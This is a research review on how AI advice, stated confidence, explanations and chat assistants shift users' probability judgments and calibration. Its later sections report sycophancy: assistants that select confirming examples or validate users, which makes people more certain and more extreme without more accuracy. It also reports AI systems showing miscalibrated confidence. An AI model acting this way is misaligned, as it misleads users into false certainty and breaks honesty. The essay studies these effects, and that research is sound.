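Studies since Steyvers and colleagues' confirm that an AI's presentation affects people, but sounding surer doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people for judgments from 0% to 100% before and after they read an AI's message. People judged how likely a claim was to be true in the fact-checking half of the study and how much they agreed with an opinion in the other half. The messages varied in how much supporting detail they gave and how confident they sounded.

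Detailed, moderately confident messages were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident messages also changed people's estimates, but were less likely to make them switch sides. Some people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. This happened more often when the AI sounded unsure, so hedging can confuse readers as well as make them cautious.

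This design includes the first judgment that Steyvers and colleagues left out. But Wu and colleagues' main measures track movement towards or away from the AI's position, so they don't show whether people's probabilities became more accurate. The slider also didn't allow exactly 50%, so people with no opinion had to take a side before seeing any output from the AI.

Explanations may change how people use an AI without changing how confident they are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or explained nothing, with averages between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. They were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive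 and story-like explanations made people follow the AI more, largely when it was wrong, without changing their overall accuracy or calibration. These results don't contradict those of Steyvers and colleagues, who asked about confidence in the AI's answer. Longer or more persuasive explanations therefore won't necessarily make users more overconfident about their own decisions.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how well people evaluated AI responses of different lengths. People were most accurate with medium-length responses, so a middle length may be best for catching mistakes. But whether the AI was right mattered much more than length. People answered correctly an estimated 71% to 81% of the time when the AI was right, and 25% to 54% when it was wrong.

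People pick up some clues from the text. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants thought an AI sounded more confident when it gave genuine answers than when it made things up. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers of default explanations do slightly better than chance.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-written explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy, and that the mere presence of text was responsible. But two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made all 2,730 judgments in place of human readers. It would be worthwhile to run a similar test with people, giving some of them an explanation with no useful content to see how much confidence comes from simply having something to read.

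People disagree about what labels stating an AI's confidence mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users about designs for such labels. Some read a percentage as the chance that the response was correct, and others as the share of the response that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even perfectly calibrated percentages could therefore mislead people who don't read them as the chance that the response is correct.

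Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, adding confidence labels, percentages and source indicators to responses about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators had small effects on how people saw the chatbot before they learned whether the response was correct, and none afterwards. People were sceptical of the medical responses whichever indicator they saw.

### Do cited sources help?

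There is evidence that links to sources could improve calibration, because users can check them, and also that they could inflate confidence if users treat a link as proof.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) invited people to ask a question-answering website anything they liked. The site returned AI answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from earlier questions. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have revealed problems, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

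*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of sources in a large preregistered experiment, after an earlier study had found that people rarely clicked on them. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, sources made people more confident in their responses, and checking them helped people work out when to rely on the AI, but some overreliance remained. In the terms of the third section, sources can raise confidence without adding knowledge if people don't check them, and checking can add that knowledge. A before-and-after study could measure this by recording who opens the links and calculating resolution and calibration error separately for people who do and people who don't. It would also need to assign some people at random to check the sources.

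### Training models with the listener in mind

Assistants don't hedge much unless someone makes them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research showing that models tend to prioritise helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible. If people prefer detailed, confident explanations when comparing two responses, the training will favour those explanations whether or not the answers are right.

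Two methods from 2024 tried to correct this by training models on how their answers affect a listener's confidence. *Linguistic calibration* rewards a model for writing text that lets a simulated reader make well-calibrated probability forecasts. LACIE ("listener-aware finetuning") uses a simulated listener who accepts or rejects each answer, and trains the model to use wording that gets its right answers accepted and its wrong ones rejected. Both methods aim to improve the reader's beliefs, which is closer to the goal of a before-and-after study than grading the model's own confidence score.

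Later methods mostly focus on how the model expresses its confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models to state their confidence in words. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, described in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, trains them to use hedging phrases more accurately. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a model's finished answer, so the model needs no retraining.

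Yeh and colleagues' method represents a phrase such as "probably" as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number, because readers understand the same phrase differently. In tests on three sets of questions with five families of models, it reduced miscalibration by up to 58% on material similar to what it had been tuned on. But wording alone can't correct for the differences between readers. If "probably" means 60% to some readers and 85% to others, using it for an answer with a 70% chance of being right will leave the first group not sure enough and the second too sure, even if the model's estimate of its own reliability is accurate.

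## How do probability judgments move when people receive AI advice?

Most experiments on AI advice measure overreliance by counting answers. The researchers take the questions on which the AI was wrong and count how often people switched to its answer, or how often they ended up agreeing with it. Neither count changes when advice shifts someone's confidence without changing their answer. Here are two examples, both on a question with two options:

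- **Weakened confidence in a right answer.** A user is 70% sure of the right answer. The AI recommends the wrong one, and the user's confidence in the right answer falls to 55%. The user still chooses it, so nobody counts this as overreliance. But the Brier score for the question more than doubles, from 0.09 to 0.2025.
- **Strengthened confidence in a wrong answer.** A user is 70% sure of a wrong answer. The AI endorses it, and the user becomes 95% sure. The Brier score rises from 0.49 to 0.9025. A count of switches leaves this case out. A count of agreement with wrong advice includes it, but would also have included it if the user had stayed at 70%.

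### Finer measures of reliance

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) includes confidence in its measure of "appropriate reliance". The measure gives people credit in four situations: they end up right although the AI was wrong, they switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, they and the AI were both right and their confidence rises, or they and the AI were both wrong and their confidence falls. It would correctly give no credit to the user who became 95% sure of a wrong answer. But it would give full credit to the user whose confidence fell from 70% to 55%, because that user's final answer was right.

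Psychologists who study advice between people often use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far someone moves towards an adviser's number:

weight of advice = (second judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If someone gives a statement a 30% chance, sees that the AI gives it 80%, and then says 45%, they have moved 15 of the 50 points between their first answer and the AI's, so the weight is 0.3.

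The weight of advice captures changes in probability that don't change a person's answer, but it works only when the AI gives a number that differs from the person's own. Suppose a user and an AI each judge a statement 70% likely, using separate evidence and starting from even odds. Each piece of evidence favours the statement by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84%. The user should become surer, but the weight of advice is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The formula also leaves out the correct answer, so a weight of 0.3 could mean that the user relied too little on excellent advice or too much on useless advice.

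*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides the gap into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

In an invented example, a user and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI says it is confident on 50 of them, and it is right on 40 of those. It says it is unsure on the other 50, and it is right on 20 of those.

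| | Follows the AI when it is confident | Follows the AI when it is unsure | Right answers | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 50 times | 0 times | 70 | 10 |
| Real user | 20 times | 10 times | 50 | 10 |
| Following as rarely as the real user, but on the best occasions | 30 times | 0 times | 58 | 6 |

The real user gets 20 fewer answers right than the ideal user, losing 12 by following the AI too rarely and eight by following it on the wrong occasions. But both users follow wrong advice 10 times, so they would get the same score on a simple count of overreliance. Even the ideal user sometimes follows wrong advice, because nobody can tell in advance which of the AI's confident answers are wrong.

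This framework separates two kinds of error that other measures combine. But in this form it scores final answers rather than probabilities, so it would also miss a fall from 70% to 55%.

### Self-knowledge and the benefit of advice

In a study by Caplin and colleagues, people working alone correctly judged from photographs whether someone was over 21 about 65.5% of the time. Access to an AI's estimates raised this by 6.9 percentage points. They could have gained more, because the AI was more accurate than about 94% of the people working alone. Of the participants who saw its estimates, 68% would have done better by always following them. They rarely copied the AI. Their answers were within a point of its estimates only 6% of the time, compared with 2% for people who couldn't see the estimates.

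Overconfidence is one likely reason. Among people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

The study is less informative about whether the AI made people more overconfident. Caplin and colleagues plot overconfidence with and without the AI, but their text gives an average only for people working alone, and they mainly analyze accuracy. If average confidence had stayed the same, the 6.9-point gain in accuracy would have cut overconfidence from 10.6 points to about 4. Average overconfidence would have risen only if the AI had raised average confidence by more than 6.9 points.

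The researchers estimate that people with low ability and good calibration gained nearly 10 points from the AI, while people with high ability and poor calibration gained the least. More confident people lost out more on photographs that the AI judged correctly, which suggests they rejected good advice, while less confident people lost out more when the AI was wrong, which suggests they accepted bad advice.

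Poor calibration also limited how much the AI could reduce inequality. The AI narrowed the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.84 points to 3.86. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have shrunk to 2.30 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the least able people, who had the most to gain, were also among the worst calibrated.

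That estimate assumes that improving someone's calibration would give them the same benefit that well-calibrated people already get. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI but not calibration. Well-calibrated people may differ in other ways that help them use advice, though adjusting for scores on a short intelligence test barely changed the result.

### Small changes in the middle, large ones at the extremes

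In the two-stage experiment by Kovach and colleagues, the second judgment was identical to the first in 78.6% of the 60,252 pairs, and 32 of the 377 participants never changed an answer. The average change was 7.8 points across all pairs, and about 36 points among the pairs where the judgment changed.

How people's judgments moved depended on whether the AI's message contradicted their first judgment, and how strongly. The table compares their average second judgments with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would give. The calculation uses the AI's real error rates. The AI said "More likely Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not.

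| AI's message | First judgment that the person is over 21 | Average second judgment | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 21 | 2.5% | 31.8% | 6.6% |
| Over 21 | 45% | about 53% | 69% |
| Under 21 | 55% | about 47% | 23% |
| Under 21 | 97.6% | 77.6% | 91% |

(The middle rows apply the average movement for first judgments within ten points of 50%.)

By this standard, people reacted too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain. But the calculation assumes that their first judgments were well calibrated, and people who say 2.5% are often overconfident. If 30% of the people in those photographs were over 21, Bayes' rule would give 54% after the AI's message, and moving to 31.8% would be too small a change. The calculation also assumes that the AI's message was independent of what the person had already seen in the photograph, which isn't quite true. Participants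 and the AI agreed on 62.5% of the photographs, compared with the roughly 56% expected if their errors had been unrelated.

The size of a change in judgment doesn't show whether the judgment improved. That requires scoring the second judgments against the truth, which Kovach and colleagues do only by counting which side of 50% they fell on. By that measure, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. The researchers do calculate a mean squared error, which is the Brier score, for the first judgments, and use it to sort participants by ability. The median participant scored 0.267, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the errors they report for the second judgments measure how well various theories predict participants' answers, not how close those answers came to the truth. The study describes in detail how beliefs moved but doesn't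 show whether calibration improved, which could be calculated from the same data.

The theory that best combined accuracy with simplicity is called *weighted inertial updating*. It assumes that people first check whether their judgment already fits the message. If someone has said 80% and the AI says "More likely Over 21", the two are compatible, so the person changes nothing. If the judgment contradicts the message, the person moves part of the way towards 50%, the nearest probability that would fit:

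second judgment = w × first judgment + (1 − w) × 0.5

Kovach and colleagues estimated w at 0.44. For a first judgment of 2.5%, the formula then predicts a second judgment of 29%, close to the 31.8% that people gave on average. Inertial updating, with only w to estimate, captured 91% of the predictable variation in the data, while a distorted version of Bayes' rule, with three numbers to estimate, captured 42%. But the distorted Bayes' rule fitted about a third of participants better than a more flexible version of inertial updating did.

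The experiment provides little evidence that people become more confident when AI advice agrees with them. After the message "More likely Over 21", first judgments above about 62% didn't move on average, although they had plenty of room to rise. After "More likely Under 21", the same was true of judgments below about 31%, which had room to fall. People may have read the message as "you are on the right side" and seen no reason to change their judgment. Anchoring on the first answer may also have held them back. The message was only a few words long and gave no reasons, so a fluent explanation that agrees with the user could have a different effect.

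Telling people how accurate the AI was made almost no difference to how they changed their judgments. Half of the participants learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and each message reminded them of its success rates for people over and under 21. The other half learned nothing about its accuracy but already had a reasonable idea, guessing 67% on average, which may partly explain why the information had so little effect. Individual attitudes mattered more. People who thought the AI was more accurate gave its messages more weight, and people who were more confident in their own first judgments gave them less.

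### An earlier result from radiologists

Economists had already found that experts make too little use of AI predictions. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities for various conditions in chest X-rays. According to Caplin and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, yet it didn't improve their performance on average. Kovach and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own assessment, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*, and failed to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

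Automation neglect resembles how people treat human advisers. Psychologists repeatedly find that people weigh others' advice less than their own first opinion. Kovach and colleagues also looked at data from an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who showed people identical advice and told some that it came from a human and others that it came from an AI. The two groups changed their judgments in similar ways. People may therefore underweight AI advice mainly because it is advice, and only partly because of their views of AI.

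Kovach and colleagues also found part of their pattern in the radiologists' data. When the AI was fairly certain, the radiologists revised their judgments most if it contradicted an extreme first judgment, and less if they had started near the middle. So the pattern doesn't seem to depend on terse messages or untrained participants, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

### When the AI's stated confidence is misleading

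The messages in Kovach and colleagues' experiment didn't show how sure the AI was about each photograph. Showing an AI's confidence could help people decide when to follow it, if that confidence is informative. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, tested this with 135 people who classified blurry images into 16 categories, before and after seeing an AI's advice. Showing the AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best of three AIs, but lowered them by 23% with the worst. The worst AI's confidence was also the least well calibrated, and the researchers suspected that this had misled people. But they couldn't separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy, because the same AI had both.

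Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's confidence while keeping its accuracy fixed. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, choosing from three options before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

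| Average confidence displayed | Rate of adopting advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People adopted more of the overconfident AI's wrong advice and rejected more of the underconfident AI's right advice. In both cases they lost a large part of the benefit that the calibrated AI provided. Only 29% recognised that the underconfident AI was underconfident, and only 26% recognised that the overconfident AI was overconfident. Most thought the displayed confidence was about right.

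The effect is surprisingly large for an error of 10 points. If a user copied a displayed confidence of 80% for answers that were right 70% of the time, the extra calibration error would be only 0.01. But people also use the displayed confidence to decide whether to trust the AI over themselves. A user who is 75% sure of a different answer could keep it if the AI shows 70% but switch if it shows 80%. A small error in the AI's stated confidence can therefore change many answers when people's own confidence is close to it.

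In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback after each practice question and on the AI's overall performance. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, and participants adopted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its right advice, so their results did not improve significantly. They seem to have concluded from the AI's excessive confidence that its answers were bad, although the answers were as good as before. Ideally, they would have subtracted 10 points from the displayed confidence.

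Fregosi and colleagues found an even larger difference in a study with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. A simulated AI suggested an answer to each puzzle, with a label showing whether it was highly, moderately or slightly confident. Half of its answers were right. The researchers called its confidence "calibrated" when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and "miscalibrated" when the reverse was true. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

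Under the definition in the first section, a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Fregosi and colleagues varied something closer to discrimination. Leaving aside the moderate labels, one set of labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and the other set had them backwards. The 18-point gap is therefore the difference between ideal labels and labels that always mislead, and real AI systems fall in between.

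The researchers also measured two kinds of error. *Automation bias* is how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, divided by how often they kept their right answer when the AI was wrong. *Conservatism bias* is how often people who were wrong at first rejected the AI's right answer, divided by how often they accepted it. A value above 1 means the error was more common than the correct response.

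| | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated labels | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Miscalibrated labels | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

The pattern in the table can be explained by people simply believing the labels. This is a simpler explanation than the one Fregosi and colleagues suggest, that people sensed when the labels were miscalibrated and resisted the advice. Automation bias counts only wrong advice, and wrong advice with a "miscalibrated" label is wrong advice given with high confidence, so the table has the same figure for both. Conservatism bias counts only right advice, which came with low confidence when its label was "miscalibrated". People could therefore produce the whole pattern without noticing miscalibration, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that most people failed to notice it when nobody pointed it out.

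Rejecting good advice was the bigger problem in this experiment. Even when the AI was wrong and highly confident, people who started with the right answer kept it more often than not. When the AI was right but unsure, people who started with a wrong answer usually kept it.

The puzzles came in the same order for everyone, and each puzzle always had the same label, so some of the differences could come from the puzzles. Participants rated their own confidence on a four-point scale, which can't produce a Brier score. Li and colleagues measured choices and ratings of trust. Both experiments show that an AI's misplaced confidence can worsen people's decisions, but they don't measure how much of that confidence people adopt in their own probabilities.

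### Handing over judgment, memory or both

The effect on confidence may also depend on which part of the work the AI takes over. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, studied *cognitive offloading*, or handing some mental work to a tool. Their participants made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of support for memory and for judgment. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who worked without help. Those who handed over judgment became overconfident, but those who handed over both became underconfident.

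More help led to less confidence, possibly because people who hand over everything are more aware that they contributed little. People who still have to remember the details of a case may feel that the decision is theirs, even if the AI made the judgment.

Another, less psychological explanation is that accuracy may have risen more than confidence. Suppose someone is 70% sure and right 70% of the time when working alone, and 75% sure and right 85% of the time with the AI. They go from perfectly calibrated to underconfident by 10 points, but their Brier score improves from 0.21 to about 0.14 because they get more answers right. This kind of miscalibration is much less worrying than becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

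The timing of the help may matter as well. *Harder Than You Think* describes eight experiments, with 2,440 participants, on how well people distinguish their own ability from outside assistance. People judged their performance more accurately when the assistance came after a delay or when they had to choose to use it. Two-stage elicitation delays the AI's output, so it may understate overconfidence for this reason as well as through anchoring. (The later section on lasting effects returns to what happens to people's confidence in themselves.)

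### How people can under-use and over-use the same AI

Some of these experiments found that people gave AI advice too little weight, and others found that people followed it when it was wrong. The same person can do both on the same set of questions.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on ten two-option questions. Each time, the user gives the AI's answer a 30% chance and the AI gives it 80%. After seeing the advice, the user moves to 45%, which is a weight of advice of 0.3. The AI's answer is right on seven of the ten.

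| | Before the advice (30%) | After the advice (45%) | Best single probability (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score when the AI is right | 0.49 | 0.3025 | 0.09 |
| Brier score when the AI is wrong | 0.09 | 0.2025 | 0.49 |
| Average Brier score | 0.37 | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

On the three questions the AI got wrong, its advice lowered the user's confidence in the right answer from 70% to 55%, as in the example at the start of this section. A researcher who looked only at those questions would conclude that the user had relied on the AI too much. But over all ten questions, the user should have relied on it more, moving to 70% confidence in the AI's answer each time, a weight of 0.8. That would have made the three bad cases worse but improved the average. The user also never switched answers, so a count of switches would show that they followed no wrong advice and rejected seven pieces of right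 advice.

Harm from wrong advice is not, by itself, evidence of overreliance. If people can't tell when the AI is wrong, they can't benefit from its right answers without also being misled by some of its wrong ones. To show that people rely on an AI too much overall, a researcher has to find that moving their probabilities less toward its advice would have improved their average score across all advice, right and wrong.

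People can also under-use advice that contradicts them and over-use advice that agrees with them. Suppose the user and the AI both give a statement a 70% chance. If they used separate evidence, the user can justifiably go up to 84%. But if the AI relied on the same clues and makes the same mistakes, its agreement adds no information and the user should stay at 70%. Treating the agreement as independent confirmation would then add about 0.02 to the Brier score. The radiologists' two errors could combine to produce this pattern. Giving the AI too little weight would make them move too little when it disagreed, while neglecting the overlap between its evidence and theirs could make them too sure when it agreed.

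Averages can conceal both errors when different people make them. In Caplin and colleagues' study, the more confident participants seem to have rejected good advice and the less confident ones to have accepted bad advice. Telling everyone to trust the AI more would help some of these people and harm others. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, a warning about the AI's confidence likewise reduced one error but increased the other.

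## Do conversations with an AI assistant make users overconfident?

In most of the experiments in this section, people who talked to an AI assistant became surer of their views, or were surer than people without one. They became overconfident only where their accuracy didn't rise as much as their confidence. Unlike the AI advice in the last section, chat assistants respond to what the user has just said and may simply agree with it. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and validate the user *sycophancy*.

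Few of these experiments produced numbers that a researcher could grade with a proper scoring rule, so each experiment's measure matters as much as its result.

### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the LSAT law-school admission test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

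On average they got 13.0 right but estimated 16.5, though nobody got more than 16 right.

The comparison group was 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study by other researchers. They averaged 9.5 right answers. Nobody had randomly assigned people to one study or the other, so the two samples may have differed in motivation, education or much else. The comparison is good enough to show that ChatGPT helped, since the gap in scores is large and GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT made people overestimate themselves more.

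For their second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own group without AI. They split 500 people between working with AI and working without it, promised a bonus for accurate estimates, and analysed the results of 452.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated right answers | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Share of answers right | 67% | 49% |
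| Average confidence in each answer (0 to 100) | 85 | 75 |
| AUC of confidence (right against wrong answers) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

(The average confidence is a calculation from the separate averages that the researchers give for right and wrong answers.)

People without AI overestimated their scores just as much as people with it. On single answers, the ChatGPT users were less overconfident. If we read the confidence slider as a percentage, they were overconfident by 18 points and the others by 27, because the ChatGPT users were about 10 points more confident but 18 points more accurate.

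However, someone with no idea on a five-option question has a 20% chance of being right, and might still put the slider at zero, or "unsure". Rescaling the answers so that zero means 20% gives 21 points of overconfidence with ChatGPT and 32 without, so overconfidence is still lower with ChatGPT.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* presents these experiments as evidence that AI widens the gap between people's scores and their estimates, but only the first study supports this. Its statistical model put the bias in people's estimates at 0.45 with ChatGPT and 0.23 in the earlier sample. In the second study, the bias was 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second comparison deserves more weight because the same researchers recruited both groups and gave them the same incentive. However, they excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of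 those with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. Removing hasty people from mainly one group could distort the comparison in either direction.

Participants in the first study also predicted their scores before they started. They expected to get 16.0 problems right with the AI's help, so most of the overestimate was there before the first problem. Their estimate of how many they would get right alone stayed at about 11.6. Their estimate of how many ChatGPT would solve by itself rose from 16.5 before the study to 17.7 afterwards, about four more than it actually solved. Reading its explanations may have contributed to this rise, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise trust in an AI's answers.

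When describing how they had worked, 59% of participants said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does this and thinks ChatGPT gets nearly 18 out of 20 questions right will expect a high score. They overestimate ChatGPT's accuracy, but may not overestimate their own reasoning.

This would also help explain why the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, disappeared among ChatGPT users. In the first study, 114 of the 246 participants scored either 14 or 15, so there were smaller differences in performance for people to be unaware of. Participants who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies.

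These experiments have an answer key, a confidence rating for every answer and public data, so a researcher who treats the slider ratings as rough probabilities could calculate Brier scores. But each participant judged each problem only once, with or without ChatGPT, so the data can't show how a conversation changed anyone's answer or confidence.

### How agreement can make a perfect reasoner certain

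Conversations could also inflate confidence in a way that has little to do with trusting the AI's answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a sycophantic assistant can make people certain of a false belief even if they reason perfectly. The paper models a user who always updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, and whose only mistake is to assume that the assistant's examples come from the real world, when the assistant has picked them to match what the user said.

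For example, suppose a coin is weighted to land heads either 70% of the time (theory H) or 30% of the time (theory T). Based on what they have seen so far, a user gives H a 60% chance and T a 40% chance, then asks an assistant about past tosses.

1. The user tells the assistant which theory they have in mind. In the model, people pick theories in proportion to their beliefs, so 60% of users in this position name H and 40% name T.
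2. An unbiased assistant ignores this and reports real tosses. If the coin favours tails, about seven in ten of them are tails, and every user gradually comes round to T.
3. A sycophantic assistant reports tosses that match the theory the user named. Users who named H hear about seven heads in every ten tosses, whatever the coin really does.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule. Each head multiplies the odds on H by 0.7/0.3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Seven heads and three tails multiply the odds by about 30, which takes the user from 60% to 98% sure of H.
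5. Users who named T hear about seven tails and three heads, and by the same arithmetic become 95% sure of T.

Every user is now nearly certain, but none of them has learned anything about the coin. Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of theories. Write p(h) for the user's belief in theory h, and p(d|h) for the chance of seeing example d if h is true. After seeing d, the user's belief in h is

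p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / Σ p(d|h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the theories. The bottom of the fraction is how likely the user thought example d was. The sycophantic assistant picks its example from whichever theory the user named, and users name theories in proportion to their beliefs, so the assistant produces d with exactly that same probability. To find the average new belief, we multiply p(h|d) by the probability of d and add up over all examples. The two matching terms cancel:

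average new belief in h = Σ p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

The average belief across many users stays where it started. In the coin example, it remains at 60% for H, but now some users are nearly sure of H and the rest are nearly sure of T. Whether a user ends up certain of the truth depends on which theory they happened to name before hearing any examples.

Batista and Griffiths don't calculate the effect on a Brier score, but it is easy to work out. Suppose the users were well calibrated at the start, so H is true 60% of the time in cases like this. Their expected score before the conversation is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After a long conversation they are certain but wrong 48% of the time, so their expected score is 0.48. For any starting belief q, the expected score doubles from q(1 − q) to 2q(1 − q), and the whole increase is calibration error.

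### Finding a rule with an AI's help

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 ("certainly incorrect") to 100 ("certainly correct"). GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all.

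The researchers varied how the AI chose its sequences. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a confirming AI might offer 8-10-12, while a disconfirming AI might offer 2-8-14, which fits the true rule but not the guess.

| What the AI did | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Gave sequences that matched the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the game with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
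| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | (graph only) |
| Gave sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions became slightly more confident, although 94% of them finished with the wrong rule. People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as that group and lost most of their confidence. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery. People who received praise found the rule twice as often as those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions, but with only about a hundred people per group, that difference could be due to chance.

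This is the best evidence that an ordinary chat assistant can raise confidence without adding knowledge, but it has several problems. One is that it compares users' confidence in two guesses that may be different. Someone who was 80% sure of "goes up by two" and ends 40% sure of "all even" counts as having lost 40 points of confidence, although they moved from a wrong rule to the right one.

Contradicting people may have left some of them underconfident in a correct answer. In the group whose AI contradicted their guesses, average confidence fell by 20.6 points overall but by only 15.8 among those who never found the rule. The few who did find it must therefore have lost about 50 points on average.

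More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the group with matching sequences. Those who left may have been the most confused. The puzzle also favors the theory, because most people guess a rule narrower than the true one, so examples that match their guess can never expose the error.

The ratings are close to probabilities and the puzzle has a right answer, so a researcher could calculate a Brier score for each person's first and third guesses. Batista and Griffiths report only average changes in confidence, which aren't enough to calculate these scores.

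### Political opinions and personal quarrels

Sycophancy is a more obvious worry when people talk about their opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

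Rathje and colleagues attributed the changes in certainty to one-sided facts and attributed people's enjoyment to validation. The effect on certainty resembles the coin example, where the assistant misleads the user by selecting evidence, without flattering them.

But political attitudes can't be scored against correct answers. Someone who becomes surer that a policy is wrong might be more overconfident, or might previously have been less sure than the arguments justified. The researchers also found that the agreeable chatbots made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence. That is closer to overconfidence in the sense used here, because if nearly everyone in a group claims to be above the median, some of them must be wrong, though the result doesn't show which ones.

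A smaller experiment found less difference between agreeable and independent-minded assistants. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to judge claims on their merits, one to be more sycophantic, one to be less sycophantic, and one given no special instructions.

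Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 on a five-point scale, and the average change did not differ significantly between the versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the independent version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, but the evidence for an overall difference in how often it fell was borderline after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The experiment had no control group without a conversation, so some of the rise may have come from answering a second time. As with Rathje and colleagues' results, the answers cannot be scored.

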